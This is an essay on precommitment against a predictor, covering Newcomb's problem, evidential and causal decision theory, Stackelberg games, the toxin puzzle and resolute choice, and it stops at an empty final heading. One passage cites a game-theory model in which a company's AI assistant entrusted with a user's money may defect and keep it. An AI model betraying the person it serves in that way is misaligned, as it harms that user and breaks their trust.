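# Precommitment against a predictor and the regress of earlier decisions

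## Newcomb's problem and what it means to move first

In decision theory and game theory, precommitment is a step an agent takes in advance to fix a later act or make it more likely. People precommit against their own weakness, as Ulysses did when he had his sailors tie him to the mast. They also precommit to change what somebody else does. The economist Thomas Schelling, writing on bargaining, gave the example of a general who burns the bridges behind his army so that the enemy must reckon with a force that cannot retreat.

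The general's enemy can see the bridges burn. The case is harder when the other party sees no such act and relies on a forecast of what the agent will do. The agent still seems able to gain by becoming, early enough, the sort of agent who gets a favourable forecast. But becoming that sort of agent is also a decision, and a good enough forecaster might have predicted it too.

Most discussion of the matter starts from Newcomb's problem, which the physicist William Newcomb devised and the philosopher Robert Nozick first discussed in print in 1969. An agent faces two boxes. One is transparent and holds $1,000. The other is opaque and holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. She may take the opaque box alone (one-boxing) or take both (two-boxing). Before she chooses, a Predictor has formed a forecast of her choice. If it forecast that she would take one box, it put the million in the opaque box; if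 it forecast that she would take both, it left that box empty. The agent knows all this and knows that the Predictor is usually right, but she does not know what it forecast. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* sets out the payoffs like this:

| | Forecast: one box | Forecast: two boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take two boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

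### Two ways of valuing the choice

Evidential decision theory (EDT) is the rule that one should choose the act on whose performance the expected value is highest. The agent supposes that she takes one box, asks how probable the million is on that supposition, and then does the same for two boxes. The statistician Radford Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, works the sums with a single accuracy R, the probability that the Predictor is right, which he takes to be the same for people who take one box and people who take two:

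V(one box) = R × $1,000,000

V(two boxes) = R × $1,000 + (1 − R) × $1,001,000 = $1,000 + (1 − R) × $1,000,000

At R = 0.9, taking one box has an expected value of $900,000, and taking both has an expected value of $101,000. The two values are equal at R = 0.5005, and EDT favours taking one box whenever R is higher, so the Predictor need only be slightly more accurate than a coin toss. This threshold depends on the ratio of the prizes. If the visible sum were a tenth of the hidden one, R would have to exceed 0.55.

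Causal decision theory (CDT) is the rule that one should choose the act whose causal effects have the highest expected value. Nothing the agent does now can alter the contents of the opaque box. She therefore uses one probability, p, that the million is there, and keeps it the same whichever act she is considering:

U(one box) = p × $1,000,000

U(two boxes) = p × $1,001,000 + (1 − p) × $1,000 = p × $1,000,000 + $1,000

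Taking both boxes yields exactly $1,000 more than taking one, whatever p is, and the Predictor's accuracy does not affect the comparison. This is a dominance argument because the lower row of the table is better than the upper in every column.

A dominance argument fails when the agent's choice affects the states that the argument holds fixed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a student who reasons that studying is wasted effort whether he is going to pass his exam or fail it, so he should not study. His reasoning fails because studying affects whether he passes. The argument for two boxes avoids this fault only because the agent acts too late to affect the forecast. This matters for precommitment, because the argument would be as bad as the student's if she chose while she could still affect the forecast.

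Nozick thought it was crucial that the Predictor be almost certain to be right, and that at an accuracy of 0.6 everybody would take both boxes. Neal doubts this and thinks many people would take one box even then. Several philosophers have settled on 0.9 as a working figure.

Philosophers remain split on the problem. In a 2020 survey of academic philosophers, 39.0% of respondents accepted or leaned toward taking two boxes, 31.2% accepted or leaned toward taking one, and the rest gave some other answer. Support for two boxes was much stronger among the 48 decision theorists who answered, with 73% favoring two boxes and 21% favoring one.

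### The order of events

Much of the disagreement about precommitment turns on when things happen, and it helps to have the events in a fixed order.

1. The early decision. Before anyone examines her, the agent may decide what disposition to have, a disposition being a standing tendency to act in a given way if a given situation arises.
2. The examination. The Predictor gathers the information on which its forecast will rest. It may study her brain, or only her age, her grades and her place of birth.
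3. The filling. The Predictor makes its forecast and puts the million in the opaque box or leaves it empty. The contents cannot change after that.
4. The final choice. The agent thinks for as long as she likes, and takes one box or both.

Neal's statement of the problem follows this order from the examination onwards. He insists that participants have ample time to think after the boxes are filled, because earlier thinking might influence the forecast, and EDT and CDT would then no longer clearly conflict. He also requires that participants remain free to reconsider whatever they had decided before they came in, using "free" in its everyday sense, which need not imply indeterminism. Some philosophers reject this last requirement and hold that the choice was in effect settled before the forecast. Others, including Simon Burgess, accept the order of events and treat the moment when the Predictor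 has all its information as the main dividing point.

The early decision falls on the other side of that line, where the agent is in the student's position. Suppose that the Predictor reads dispositions correctly nine times in ten and that the agent will act on whatever disposition she has. Then acquiring the one-boxing disposition has a causal expected value of $900,000, and acquiring the two-boxing disposition has one of $101,000. These are the same figures as under EDT for the final choice, but here they measure causal effects, so a causal decision theorist can accept them.

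The supposition does matter, though, because a Predictor can be accurate without the agent being able to influence it. Neal discusses a story by Viger, Hefer and Viger in which an oracle called Cassandra, who is right 99% of the time, asks one contestant only whether she is a graduate student in philosophy. She is, and because such students nearly always take both boxes, Cassandra leaves the opaque box empty. Neal objects that the contestant could work this out for herself, and so does not face a proper Newcomb problem. The story also shows that an early decision helps only if it changes something the Predictor detects. If this contestant had spent a year training herself to take one box, she would have left with nothing, because Cassandra did not ask about anything the training could have changed.

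### Four things that go by the name of commitment

Advice to "commit to one-boxing" can mean several things, which differ in what the agent can still do when she reaches the boxes.

With outside binding, some person or mechanism takes an option away. Ulysses at the mast is bound in this way, as is an agent who has hired a guard to stop her from touching the transparent box. A milder device leaves the option open but attaches a penalty. If she has signed a contract to forfeit $2,000 should she take both boxes, then taking both leaves her $1,000 worse off than taking one, and CDT and EDT agree that she should take one. Nobody finds this philosophically troubling, because it changes the payoffs or the options. The change is worth making if the Predictor will learn of it.

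An agent could also bind herself without a guard or contract, by making up her mind in a way she cannot later reverse. Whether people can do this is partly a question for psychology, and a philosopher who tells the agent simply to resolve to take one box often assumes that she can. It is also doubtful that an agent who had done this would still face Newcomb's problem when she reached the boxes, at least as Neal states it, since she would no longer be free to reconsider. The same is true of the agent with the guard. Both made their decision about Newcomb's problem at the early stage.

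An ordinary intention is weaker than either, because the agent can drop it even if it is sincere. Once the contents of the boxes are fixed, the visible $1,000 gives her a reason to drop it, and a Predictor who knows how she responds to such reasons will predict what she will do, whatever she now intends. Intending to take one box helps her only if the Predictor is naive enough to consider only her intentions, or if something else about her will make her keep the intention.

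The agent could, over time, develop a settled character of taking one box in situations of this kind, much as a person can become punctual. She could still take both boxes, but she does not. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes such a disposition as prompting first the prediction of one-boxing and then the act itself, which she still chooses freely. It adds that a causal decision theorist may call cultivating such a character rational but the resulting act irrational. These two verdicts are uncomfortable to hold together, and much of the literature on dispositions consists of attempts either to accept the pair or to avoid it.

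### Leaders and followers

Game theorists have a precise account of what a player gains by committing, and it makes "moving first" a less obvious notion than it sounds. In a Stackelberg model, named after the economist Heinrich von Stackelberg, one player is the leader and the other the follower. The leader commits to a course of action and the follower responds to it. The textbook case has two firms that compete on quantity, where a firm able to commit to its output before the other moves can do much better than if both chose at once. Conitzer (2016), in *On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies*, uses a smaller example. The row player's payoff comes first in each cell:

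| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Up | 1, 1 | 3, 0 |
| Down | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |

If the two players choose at the same time, the row player does better with Up whatever the column player does. He can see this, so he plays Left, and each of them gets 1. Now suppose she commits to Down and he knows it. His best reply is Right, so she gets 2 instead of 1, even though Down gives her less than Up in every column.

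Commitment works only if it is absolute and the follower sees it before he moves. Merely announcing Down achieves nothing, because it has the same problem as an ordinary intention. As Conitzer points out, the row player would always gain 1 by going back on her word, so the column player would expect that and play Left anyway.

Newcomb's problem has the same structure if the Predictor scores 1 for a right forecast and 0 for a wrong one. Up is taking both boxes, Down is taking only the opaque box, Left is leaving that box empty and Right is filling it. The agent's four payoffs then have the same ranking as the row player's.

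The analogy also holds for randomised choices. Conitzer lets the row player commit to playing Up with probability 0.49 and Down with probability 0.51. Right is still the better reply, and her expected payoff rises to 2.49. Similarly, if the Predictor simply predicted the more likely act, an agent known to take one box with probability 0.51 would find the million there and expect about $490 more. Nozick ruled this out by stipulating that the Predictor leaves the box empty for anyone who randomises. Neal thinks this stipulation is unmotivated, though he agrees that an agent in the standard problem typically has no reason to randomise.

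A leader differs from other players in which payoffs she can compare. Let u(b, s) be her payoff when she does b and the other player does s, and let r(b) be the follower's response to b. A leader chooses the b that maximizes u(b, r(b)), letting the response vary with her choice. A player who is not leading has to take s as given and choose the b that maximizes u(b, s). In Newcomb's problem, with a Predictor that never errs, the leader compares $1,000,000 with $1,000, so taking one box is better. The other comparison holds the Predictor's action fixed, so taking two boxes is better by $1,000. One can read the dispute over the final choice as a dispute about which of these comparisons the agent may make once the boxes are full.

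Neither comparison refers to clock time. Conitzer describes the structure of a game as "who moves when knowing what", and what the other player knows can give a player the advantage of moving first, even if that player doesn't act earlier. *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2023) studies games in which one player can pay to simulate the other and learn what the other will do. In the main example, Alice has $100,000 and may entrust it to an AI assistant from a company called Bobble. If the assistant cooperates, the two sides share a profit of $50,000; if it defects, Bobble keeps the entire $150,000. Without simulation, Alice expects to lose her money, so she declines. If simulation is subsidised so that she always runs it, she will trust the assistant only if she finds that it is going to cooperate, so Bobble does best to have it cooperate. The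 simulated player is then the Stackelberg leader, even though the assistant cooperates after Alice has handed over the money.

One might object that Bobble did move first, when it wrote the assistant's instructions. But it could just as well write them first in the version without simulation, where doing so gains it nothing. It leads because Alice responds to what the instructions will produce. The position also comes in degrees. When a simulation costs Alice $7,000, there is an equilibrium in which she simulates five times in six and otherwise trusts blindly, and Bobble has the assistant defect 7% of the time. (There is another in which she simply walks out, as before.)

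The agent in Newcomb's problem moves last in time. If she moves first in any sense, it is because whether the Predictor fills the box depends on something about her, either her disposition when the Predictor examines her or, on some views, the choice that disposition will produce.

The Predictor may not be a player at all. A follower in the strict sense has preferences and picks his best reply, whereas Nozick's Predictor has no stake in the outcome and only applies a rule. Kovařík and colleagues observe that the predictor in the Newcomb literature does not generally behave strategically. Wolpert and Benford (2009), in *What does Newcomb's paradox teach us?*, find it unclear whether the scenario is a decision problem, in which the Predictor's behaviour is fixed beforehand, or a game, in which the Predictor has a utility function and might even be the agent's enemy.

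Whether the follower has preferences or a fixed rule matters less than it seems to the question of who leads, because preferences serve only to determine his response to each commitment, and a fixed rule determines that directly. But the rule must make the Predictor's response depend on what it learns about the agent. A Predictor that wanted her to have as little as possible would always leave the opaque box empty, and no disposition would be worth acquiring. A Predictor that merely follows a rule also cannot make threats or commit itself in advance, so the comparison with Newcomb's problem will need more care where both sides have something to gain.

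Three questions remain open. The first is whether the agent can move first, that is, whether the Predictor responds to anything she does, either at the early decision or at the final choice. If it responds only to the early decision, the second question is whether it can forecast that decision too. Suppose that she resolves at twenty to become a one-boxer, but the Predictor finished examining her when she was eighteen and could already tell what she would resolve. Her resolution comes too late, and the dominance argument applies to it as it did to the boxes, because a one-boxing character will cost her $1,000 and bring her nothing. She should have resolved before she was eighteen. But perhaps the Predictor could have foreseen that too, from still earlier evidence, so the third question is where the regress of earlier decisions stops.

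## Commit early, but take both boxes if you did not

Causal decision theorists hold that the agent can move first only until the Predictor examines her. Before the examination, she should acquire a one-boxing disposition, because doing so makes the Predictor more likely to fill the box. Afterwards, she should take both boxes if she is still free to. On this view, she faces two decisions at different times and with different effects, so the answers can reasonably differ. Similarly, a homeowner who thinks fire insurance is worth its price would not buy it for a house that has already burned down.

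### Riches for the irrational

The view developed as a reply to what philosophers call the "why ain'cha rich" argument. People who take one box mostly leave with a million dollars, while people who take both mostly leave with a thousand, so one-boxers ask two-boxers why they aren't rich if they are so smart. Allan Gibbard and William Harper replied in 1978 that if someone predicts behaviour well and pays handsomely for predicted irrationality, irrational people will do handsomely. David Lewis adopted their reply in *Why Ain'cha Rich?* (1981). He says two-boxers never had any choice about whether to have the million, because there was no million available by the time they chose. He prefers to say that the Predictor "pre-rewards" irrationality, since "reward" suggests that the choice causes the payment.

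The reply compares what each agent got with what that agent could have got by choosing differently, given what the Predictor had already done. The one-boxer who got a million could have had $1,001,000, and the two-boxer who got a thousand could have had nothing. Robert Stalnaker (1980) makes the point in terms of bets. An agent who has just taken both boxes should bet that she will not find the million, and if she had taken one, she should have bet that she would. But this gives her no reason to wish she had chosen differently, because a different choice would have changed only the fair odds, not whether the million was there. In *Riches and Rationality* (Gallow 2021), a fictional two-boxer called Chloe concludes that the mark of rationality is the wealth people create in the long run, which may differ from the wealth they have.

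Lewis did not think this refuted the one-boxers. He asked whether everyone had to accept Gibbard and Harper's moral, whatever they took rationality to be, or whether it was just part of two-boxing doctrine. To find out, he imagined a Predictor that announces it will leave the million exactly when it predicts whichever choice EDT condemns. If there could be such a Predictor, evidential decision theorists would also end up poor and need the same excuse as two-boxers.

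The Predictor cannot reward a choice that EDT condemns unless it takes the agent by surprise, because announcing a large enough reward for an act makes that act rational by EDT's standard. Suppose the Predictor leaves the million only for people who make the choice EDT condemns, and the agent knows this. If EDT condemns taking one box, the million awaits people who take one box, so EDT recommends taking one box after all. If EDT condemns taking both, the same reasoning makes taking both the better choice. If EDT ranks the two choices equally, the Predictor never leaves the million, so taking both is better by $1,000 and the choices are not equal. Lewis called the result a standoff. One-boxers may consistently think that their riches prove something, and two-boxers may consistently deny it. *Richness and rationality*, a later defence of Lewis's assessment, likewise finds that the argument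 from riches does not settle whether CDT is adequate.

So the two-boxer's reply is coherent, but it will not persuade anyone who already doubts CDT. It does allow the causal decision theorist to say that she would like to be one of the people the Predictor favours, and would pay to become one, without thinking that such people choose well.

### What binding is worth

Simon Burgess argues that the agent can influence whether the million goes into the box until the Predictor has gathered its information. To make that as likely as possible, she needs to commit herself to taking one box before then. If she is still uncommitted once the Predictor has its information, the evidence she has supports taking both. Weber (2016) lists Burgess among the defenders of two-boxing, though Burgess says he is not simply offering a two-boxing strategy.

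Burgess also offers an explanation of why EDT's calculations seem to favour one box even at the late stage. He treats Newcomb's problem as one in which a common cause, some earlier state of the agent, lies behind both the forecast and the choice. The $900,000 figure for taking one box relies on evidence that the agent would have only if she took one box, and that evidence is hypothetical while she is still deliberating. If she uses the evidence she actually has, the calculations favour taking both boxes, as the dominance argument does. Burgess (2012), in *Newcomb's problem and its conditional evidence*, again criticises analyses that rely on evidence conditional on taking one particular option. An evidential decision theorist will answer that her theory evaluates an act by supposing it and asking what one would then expect. Burgess's explanation identifies exactly where they disagree, but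 I doubt that it would persuade her.

For the early stage, the sums show how much a causal decision theorist should pay to be bound. Let R again be the Predictor's accuracy, and suppose that without binding she would take both boxes. Then

Gain from binding before the examination = (2R − 1) × $1,000,000 − $1,000

At R = 0.9, binding herself raises the probability of the million from 0.1 to 0.9, which is worth $800,000, and costs her the visible $1,000. The net gain of $799,000 is the difference between the values already found for the two dispositions, $900,000 and $101,000. She should therefore accept any binding device that costs less than $799,000. After the examination, the same device would gain her nothing and lose her the $1,000, so she should pay up to $1,000 to avoid it.

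A causal decision theorist may not know whether the Predictor has already examined her. If q is the probability that the examination is still to come, binding herself gains her $799,000 with probability q and loses her $1,000 with probability 1 − q. Her expected gain is positive whenever q is above 1/800, so she should bind herself at once if she has even a slight suspicion that the Predictor has yet to examine her.

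Wolfgang Schwarz calls it uncontroversial that an agent who can commit herself to one-boxing before the prediction should do so. By committing he means turning her later self into an automaton that is sure to take one box. He reports that students he has taught often defend one-boxing by saying that committing to it would make the million likely. Many of them agreed that this reasoning also favours one box when both boxes are transparent, a case where EDT recommends taking both. Their argument therefore supports committing early. A causal decision theorist can accept it, and it differs from EDT's argument for taking one box after the prediction.

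### Committing by thought alone

A guard or a contract will bind the agent, but often she will have only her own mind to rely on. If she foresees that she will have a reason to take both boxes, it is unclear whether she can sincerely resolve to take only one.

Kavka (1983), in *The Toxin Puzzle*, isolates this difficulty. A billionaire shows someone a vial of toxin that would make her painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. He will pay her a million dollars tomorrow morning if at midnight tonight she intends to drink it tomorrow afternoon. A reliable brain scanner will check for the intention. She does not have to drink the toxin to get the money, which will be in her account hours before she is due to drink, and she is free to change her mind.

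If her plan at midnight is to form the intention, collect the million and leave the toxin alone, she does not intend to drink. She then reflects that a million dollars would be worth a day's illness, and thinks she might really drink the toxin. But she knows at midnight that by the afternoon the money will either be in her account or not, and drinking will make no difference to that.

Her son suggests that she arrange a penalty for not drinking, such as a contract to give all her assets to a political party she dislikes. The billionaire's terms exclude such arrangements, along with hypnosis and deliberate forgetting. She also has no evidence that earlier winners were the people who drank, so she cannot reason as an evidential decision theorist might in Newcomb's problem. In the end she grits her teeth and mutters that she will drink the toxin.

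Kavka concludes that intentions are dispositions to act that rest on reasons for acting. The million-dollar prize gives the player a reason to intend to drink the toxin but no reason to drink it, and only reasons to drink could support the intention. Kavka compares this with belief. Nobody can believe something just because believing it would be rewarded, since evidence constrains belief, and reasons for action constrain intention in the same way. Wapner (2024), in *Mathematizing the Toxin Puzzle*, built a mathematical model to find the best course of action, but its recommendation was irrational and so of no use to a rational player.

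Burgess sees the same structure in Newcomb's problem, where an agent can have a reason to intend to take only one box but no reason to take only one. This creates a difficulty for his advice that she should commit early but take both boxes if nothing binds her. If she accepts both parts, she can foresee that an ordinary resolution will leave her free at the boxes, where she will have good reason to take both. If Kavka is right about intentions, knowing this stops her from forming the resolution. Newcomb's problem is also more demanding than Kavka's, because a sincere intention that will later lapse would satisfy Kavka's scanner but might not satisfy the Predictor.

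Some people can still commit themselves mentally. Kavka exempts those who take pride in never releasing themselves from a promise to themselves, because their pride gives them a further reason to drink the toxin, much as a contract would. Others may be able to train themselves not to reconsider. Even an unreliable commitment can be worth making. Suppose that before the examination the agent can form a resolve that will hold with probability k, and that the Predictor is right nine times in ten whichever choice she makes. Her expected payoff is then $101,000 + k × $799,000, so a resolve with an even chance of holding raises it by nearly $400,000. By Kavka's argument, though, an agent who is certain to reconsider, and certain to act on her reasons when she does, cannot get k above zero just by wanting to.

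The philosopher J. L. Mackie remarked that the best character to have would be one that fools the Predictor. Somebody with this character would look like a one-boxer at the examination, then take both boxes and leave with $1,001,000. She could not plan the change, since a good Predictor might detect the plan, so she has to hope for a change of temperament that she does not expect. *A Unified Pyrrhonian Resolution of the Toxin Problem* describes the resulting instability in both puzzles, where a rational person reasons through the possibilities, notices the inconsistencies and reaches an impasse. The hope is also a poor bet. If she fools the Predictor with probability f and takes both boxes regardless, she can expect $1,000 + f × $1,000,000, which exceeds the $900,000 expected from reliable one-boxing only if f is above 0.899. If the Predictor is right nine times in ten about people like her,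 f is only 0.1.

### Satan's Apple

Some agents cannot bind themselves, and CDT predictably leaves them poorer than they might have been. Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne (2003) defend CDT against complaints of this kind in *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding*, using an example that involves no Predictor.

Satan has cut an apple into infinitely many pieces and offers them to Eve one after another, faster and faster, so that all the offers come within a finite time. Eve likes apple, but she cares more about staying in the Garden of Eden, and she will be expelled if and only if she takes infinitely many pieces. In *Binding and Its Consequences*, Meacham (2010) supposes that the first piece is half the apple and worth 1/2 to her, the next is a quarter and worth 1/4, and so on, and that expulsion is worth −10.

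If taking a given piece will not affect what she does about the rest, she does better to take it. If she takes only finitely many of the others, one more will not get her expelled. If she takes infinitely many of the others, she will be expelled anyway, and taking this piece gets her more apple. This holds for every piece, so she takes them all and ends with the whole apple, worth 1, and a loss of 10. She would have been 9 units better off if she had refused every piece.

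Arntzenius and colleagues say that if Eve had to decide on all the pieces at once, she would not be rationally required to take every piece, even though taking each one is dominant. She would have no best option, because for any finite number of pieces there is a larger one. Her position is similar if she can bind herself at the start, and she can then commit to taking the first million pieces and no more. But if she cannot bind herself and is sure that her present choice never influences her later ones, a plan to stop after a million will not hold. When the next piece arrives, taking it is better than refusing it, and the same is true of each piece after that. They conclude that she is then rationally required to take every piece, even though this gets her expelled.

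To make the conclusion easier to accept, Arntzenius and colleagues replace Eve with infinitely many advisers in separate cubicles, each of whom decides about one piece and wants only what is best for Eve. Adviser 37 knows that he cannot affect the others, so he should recommend taking piece 37. An evidential decision theorist might say that his refusal would be evidence that similar advisers also refuse, but Arntzenius and colleagues, as causal decision theorists, do not count that as a reason. The advisers reason well, and Eve is still expelled. Likewise, they say, a person who cannot bind herself may suffer for that inability without being irrational.

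Ulysses had himself tied to the mast because he expected the Sirens to distort his values. Eve's values stay the same throughout, as do those of the agent in Newcomb's problem, so that problem is relevant to her case. But Eve needs a much stronger kind of binding. A resolve that holds half the time serves the agent in Newcomb's problem well, whereas if each of Eve's later choices had an independent one-in-ten-million chance of going wrong, she would almost certainly take infinitely many pieces.

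### Meacham's objection

Meacham calls the general principle behind this defence the Binding Principle. According to this principle, a counterintuitive result does not count against a decision theory if it arises only for agents who cannot bind themselves. Arntzenius and colleagues confirmed to him that this was their position.

He first asks what the ability to bind oneself would have to be. The principle needs it to be an extra option, an act available now that takes Eve straight to the outcome her plan would have produced. Willpower, the ability to make a plan and always carry it through, would not help her as long as she remains a causal decision theorist. If her plan follows CDT, it leads where CDT would have led her anyway, and if it departs from CDT, she stops following the theory when she carries it out. This fits what the toxin puzzle suggested about resolving to do what one will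 have no reason to do.

The principle has an unwelcome effect on the "why ain'cha rich" argument. Causal decision theorists have tried to weaken that argument by finding cases in which evidential decision theorists do badly too. Gibbard and Harper's case is Newcomb's problem with both boxes transparent. EDT and CDT both recommend taking both boxes, whatever the agent sees. The Predictor foresees this, so both kinds of agent tend to leave with $1,000, while agents who would take one box no matter what they saw tend to leave with $1 million.

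Frank Arntzenius later proposed another case. The Yankees and the Red Sox play ten games, and the Yankees have a 90% chance of winning each. A bet on the Yankees wins $1 or loses $2, and a bet on the Red Sox wins $2 or loses $1. Before each bet, an infallible predictor tells the agent whether she will win it. A causal decision theorist ignores the prediction and backs the Yankees, so she can expect to be $7 ahead after ten games. An evidential decision theorist always backs the Red Sox, because she would rather win $2 than $1 if told she will win, and would rather lose $1 than $2 if told she will lose. She can expect to be $7 down. *Arntzenius on ‘Why ain’cha rich?’* (2012) argues that the example is subtly incoherent. Weatherson (2024), in *Why ain’t evidentialists rich?*, has since described a different case, with choices spread over time, in which EDT predictably does worse.

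Under the Binding Principle, neither the transparent boxes nor the baseball bets count against EDT. An evidential decision theorist who could bind herself would do so before she saw the boxes or heard the predictor, and would do as well as anyone. But CDT still has a problem in Meacham's case, where the Predictor makes its forecast before the agent is born. Nothing she does can affect the forecast, so she has no causal reason to bind herself to one box even if she can, and she ends up with $1,000. The principle does not excuse CDT for this result, because the result does not come from an inability to bind herself. Anyone who uses the principle to defend CDT in the apple case has to give up two of CDT's replies to one-boxers.

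Meacham still rejects the principle, comparing it to an older defence of CDT. In a story that Gibbard and Harper discuss, a man must go to Damascus or Aleppo, and Death, an excellent predictor, will be waiting in the city where it predicted he would go. Under CDT, any reason the man finds to expect that he will go to one city is a reason to prefer the other. Some defenders of CDT replied that he could let a coin decide. If Death cannot predict the coin, the man has an even chance of surviving. But the man in the story has no such coin and is almost certain to die. Meacham argues that if CDT gives bad advice to him, it is no defence that it would give good advice to a man with a coin. Similarly, it is no defence of CDT's advice to Eve that she would have been all right if she could bind herself, because she is not in that situation.

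He grants that a theory deserves no blame for a disaster that every theory would lead to. But he thinks some theories would save Eve without binding, and he constructs one, cohesive decision theory. A comprehensive strategy assigns an act to every decision problem an agent might face. Under cohesive decision theory, the agent should perform the act that the best strategy assigns to her present problem, where the best strategy is the one with the highest expected utility given her initial beliefs and values. Roughly, she should do what she would have bound herself to do. If no strategy is best, as in Eve's case, she may follow one that is good enough, so she may stop after some finite number of pieces.

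Arntzenius and colleagues can answer that if Eve refuses the million-and-first piece because her strategy says to stop there, she gives up something she wants. On their assumptions, the refusal does nothing to keep her in the Garden, since it has no influence on her later choices. They deny that there are standards of rationality for whole sequences of choices beyond the standards for each choice, and they would add that such standards could not motivate someone who always has to decide about one piece at a time. Meacham's example therefore counts against them only if it can be reasonable to follow a strategy when departing from it would be better. Defenders of resolute choice think it can, and so, on different grounds, does Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wants an agent's decisions not to vary with the time at which she makes them.

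Meacham acknowledges that his own theory has a problem. It implies that an alcoholic should go to a bar because the best strategy is to go and not drink, even if she believes she will probably drink once she is there.

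## The view that the best disposition is the one to act on

According to causal decision theory, before the predictor examines her, an agent who wants the million has to acquire a disposition to take one box, and she then has to stop herself from reconsidering it at the boxes. Some philosophers think she doesn't need to bind herself in this way. They argue that if this disposition is the best one to have, then acting on it is rational too, so a rational agent who has it will take one box.

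### Dispositions that other people can read

David Gauthier gave this view its best-known form in *Morals by Agreement* (1986). His main example was the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each of two players does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. *Prisoner Dilemma in maximization constrained* (2021) recounts that Gauthier begins with the Foole in Hobbes's *Leviathan*, who sees no reason to keep an agreement when breaking it would benefit him.

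Gauthier compares two kinds of people. A straightforward maximizer does whatever benefits him most given what others do, so he always defects. A constrained maximizer cooperates with people she takes to be cooperators and defects on everyone else. If dispositions were transparent, constrained maximizers would cooperate with one another and nobody could exploit them. Gauthier thinks people are translucent, meaning that others can judge their dispositions better than by guessing but not infallibly. Whether constraint benefits a person then depends on how accurately people judge one another.

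Let the payoffs be 1 for defecting on a cooperator, u'' for mutual cooperation, u' for mutual defection, and 0 for cooperating with a defector. Let r be the share of constrained maximizers in the population. When two of them meet, they recognise each other and cooperate with probability p. When one of them meets a straightforward maximizer, she misreads him with probability q, and he exploits her. In all other encounters both sides defect and get u'. The expected payoffs are then

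Constrained: u' + r × p × (u'' − u') − (1 − r) × q × u'

Straightforward: u' + r × q × (1 − u')

The constrained maximizer gains u'' − u' whenever she finds a partner and loses u' whenever someone exploits her. The straightforward maximizer gains 1 − u' whenever he exploits somebody. Setting the upper line above the lower and dividing through by r × q × (u'' − u') gives Gauthier's condition:

p/q > (1 − u')/(u'' − u') + (1 − r)u'/(r(u'' − u'))

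With u' = 1/3, u'' = 2/3 and half the population constrained, the right-hand side is 2 + 1, so p must be more than three times q. For these payoffs the threshold simplifies to 1 + 1/r, which is 11 if one person in ten is constrained and falls towards 2 as the constrained share of the population approaches 100%.

Franssen (1994), in *Constrained maximization reconsidered*, refined the argument to allow for accidental exploitation, which can happen when cooperators misread each other. He still found it defective as an account of a strategic choice, because it may apply only to a single actor who enters a population of people who follow simple rules rather than choosing rationally. The problem is that the formula takes r as given. Suppose p/q is 4. Constraint is then the better disposition if more than a third of the population is already constrained, but not otherwise. If everybody is choosing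 a disposition at once, each person's best choice depends on what the others choose, and the formula does not determine what they will choose.

Robert Frank, Thomas Gilovich and Dennis Regan tested how well people read one another in 1993. Sparks, Burleigh and Barclay (2016) describe the design in *We can see inside*. Ninety-nine strangers talked in groups of three for 30 minutes, knowing that they would then play a Prisoner's Dilemma, so anyone who meant to defect had a reason to seem cooperative. The payoffs were $3, $2, $1 and $0, three times those in Gauthier's worked case. After talking, each person predicted what the other two would do, which produced 198 predictions. The predictions were right more often than chance would explain.

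Sparks and colleagues ran three similar studies. Two found evidence that people could predict one another, and one did not. They pooled all three with the 1993 experiment and two others and found an odds ratio of 2.19 (95% confidence interval 1.34 to 3.57). This means the odds that a player predicted cooperation were about 2.2 times as high when the partner was going to cooperate.

This is too weak for Gauthier's purposes, at least among strangers. If people recognise a cooperator with probability 0.8, an odds ratio of 2.19 implies that they mistake a defector for a cooperator with probability 0.65. Two cooperators have to recognise each other, so p is 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 if their judgements are independent. A single mistake is enough for exploitation, so q is 0.65. That makes p/q about 1, and no other rate of recognition makes it noticeably higher. With these payoffs, constraint is the better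 disposition only if p/q is above 2, even when almost everybody else is constrained. If people could read each other as well as a Predictor who is right nine times in ten about either kind of person, p/q would be 8.1.

The experiments may understate how well people can predict each other in ordinary life. Participants talked for half an hour at most. In one of the pooled experiments, the few pairs who already knew each other predicted perfectly, though acquaintances in another did no better than chance. The experiments also recorded acts rather than dispositions, so a constrained maximizer who defected because she distrusted her partner would have looked like any other defector.

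Even when the condition holds, it shows only that the constrained disposition is worth having. Gauthier also claims that if it is rational to have a disposition, it is rational to act on it. A causal decision theorist can accept everything before that claim, but will say that a constrained maximizer facing a cooperative partner would still gain more by defecting.

### Resolute choice

Edward McClennen tried to supply the missing step by thinking about plans. Yudkowsky (2010), in *Timeless Decision Theory*, recounts his example, a game in which Row moves first and Column second. Row's payoff comes first in each cell:

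| | Column holds back | Column takes advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Row trusts | 4, 3 | 1, 4 |
| Row plays safe | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

Column does better by taking advantage, whatever Row does. Row foresees this and plays safe, so each gets 2, though both would prefer the outcome in which Row trusts Column and Column holds back. Unlike a player in the Prisoner's Dilemma, Row would cooperate if he expected Column to. McClennen therefore blames this result on Column's disposition to maximize.

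Column could buy a device that prevents him from taking advantage. If it cost him 0.2, he would end up with 2.8. McClennen calls an agent who foresees his own later choices and arranges matters around them a sophisticated chooser, and he counts Ulysses as one. A resolute chooser in Column's place would plan to hold back, do so because that was the plan, and get 3. Resolute choosers therefore do better than sophisticated ones whenever binding oneself costs something.

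In *Commitment and Resoluteness in Rational Choice*, Andreou defines resoluteness as a willingness to stick to a plan even if one believes it conflicts with one's present preferences. She explains that this can look impossible to justify, because a commitment seems redundant if the agent prefers the option she committed herself to, and keeping it seems irrational if she doesn't. Some defences of resoluteness rely on the claim that it is rational not to reconsider. According to others, an act is rational if it comes from a beneficial way of deliberating. If any of these defences succeeds, Andreou suggests, paying to precommit may be needlessly roundabout, and only irrationally irresolute people would need to do it.

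A causal decision theorist can point out that Ulysses's ropes only had to restrain him, while Column's resolve must make Column hold back and Row must also know that it will. If Row doesn't know, he plays safe and Column gets 1, his worst result. In Newcomb's problem the Predictor's accuracy meets this second requirement, since by stipulation it can tell who will really take one box. But the stipulation gives the agent no reason to keep to her plan once the boxes are filled, which is the difficulty that Kavka's toxin puzzle raised. Resolute choosers must therefore hold that having adopted the plan is itself a reason to carry it out.

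### Deciding early and deciding late

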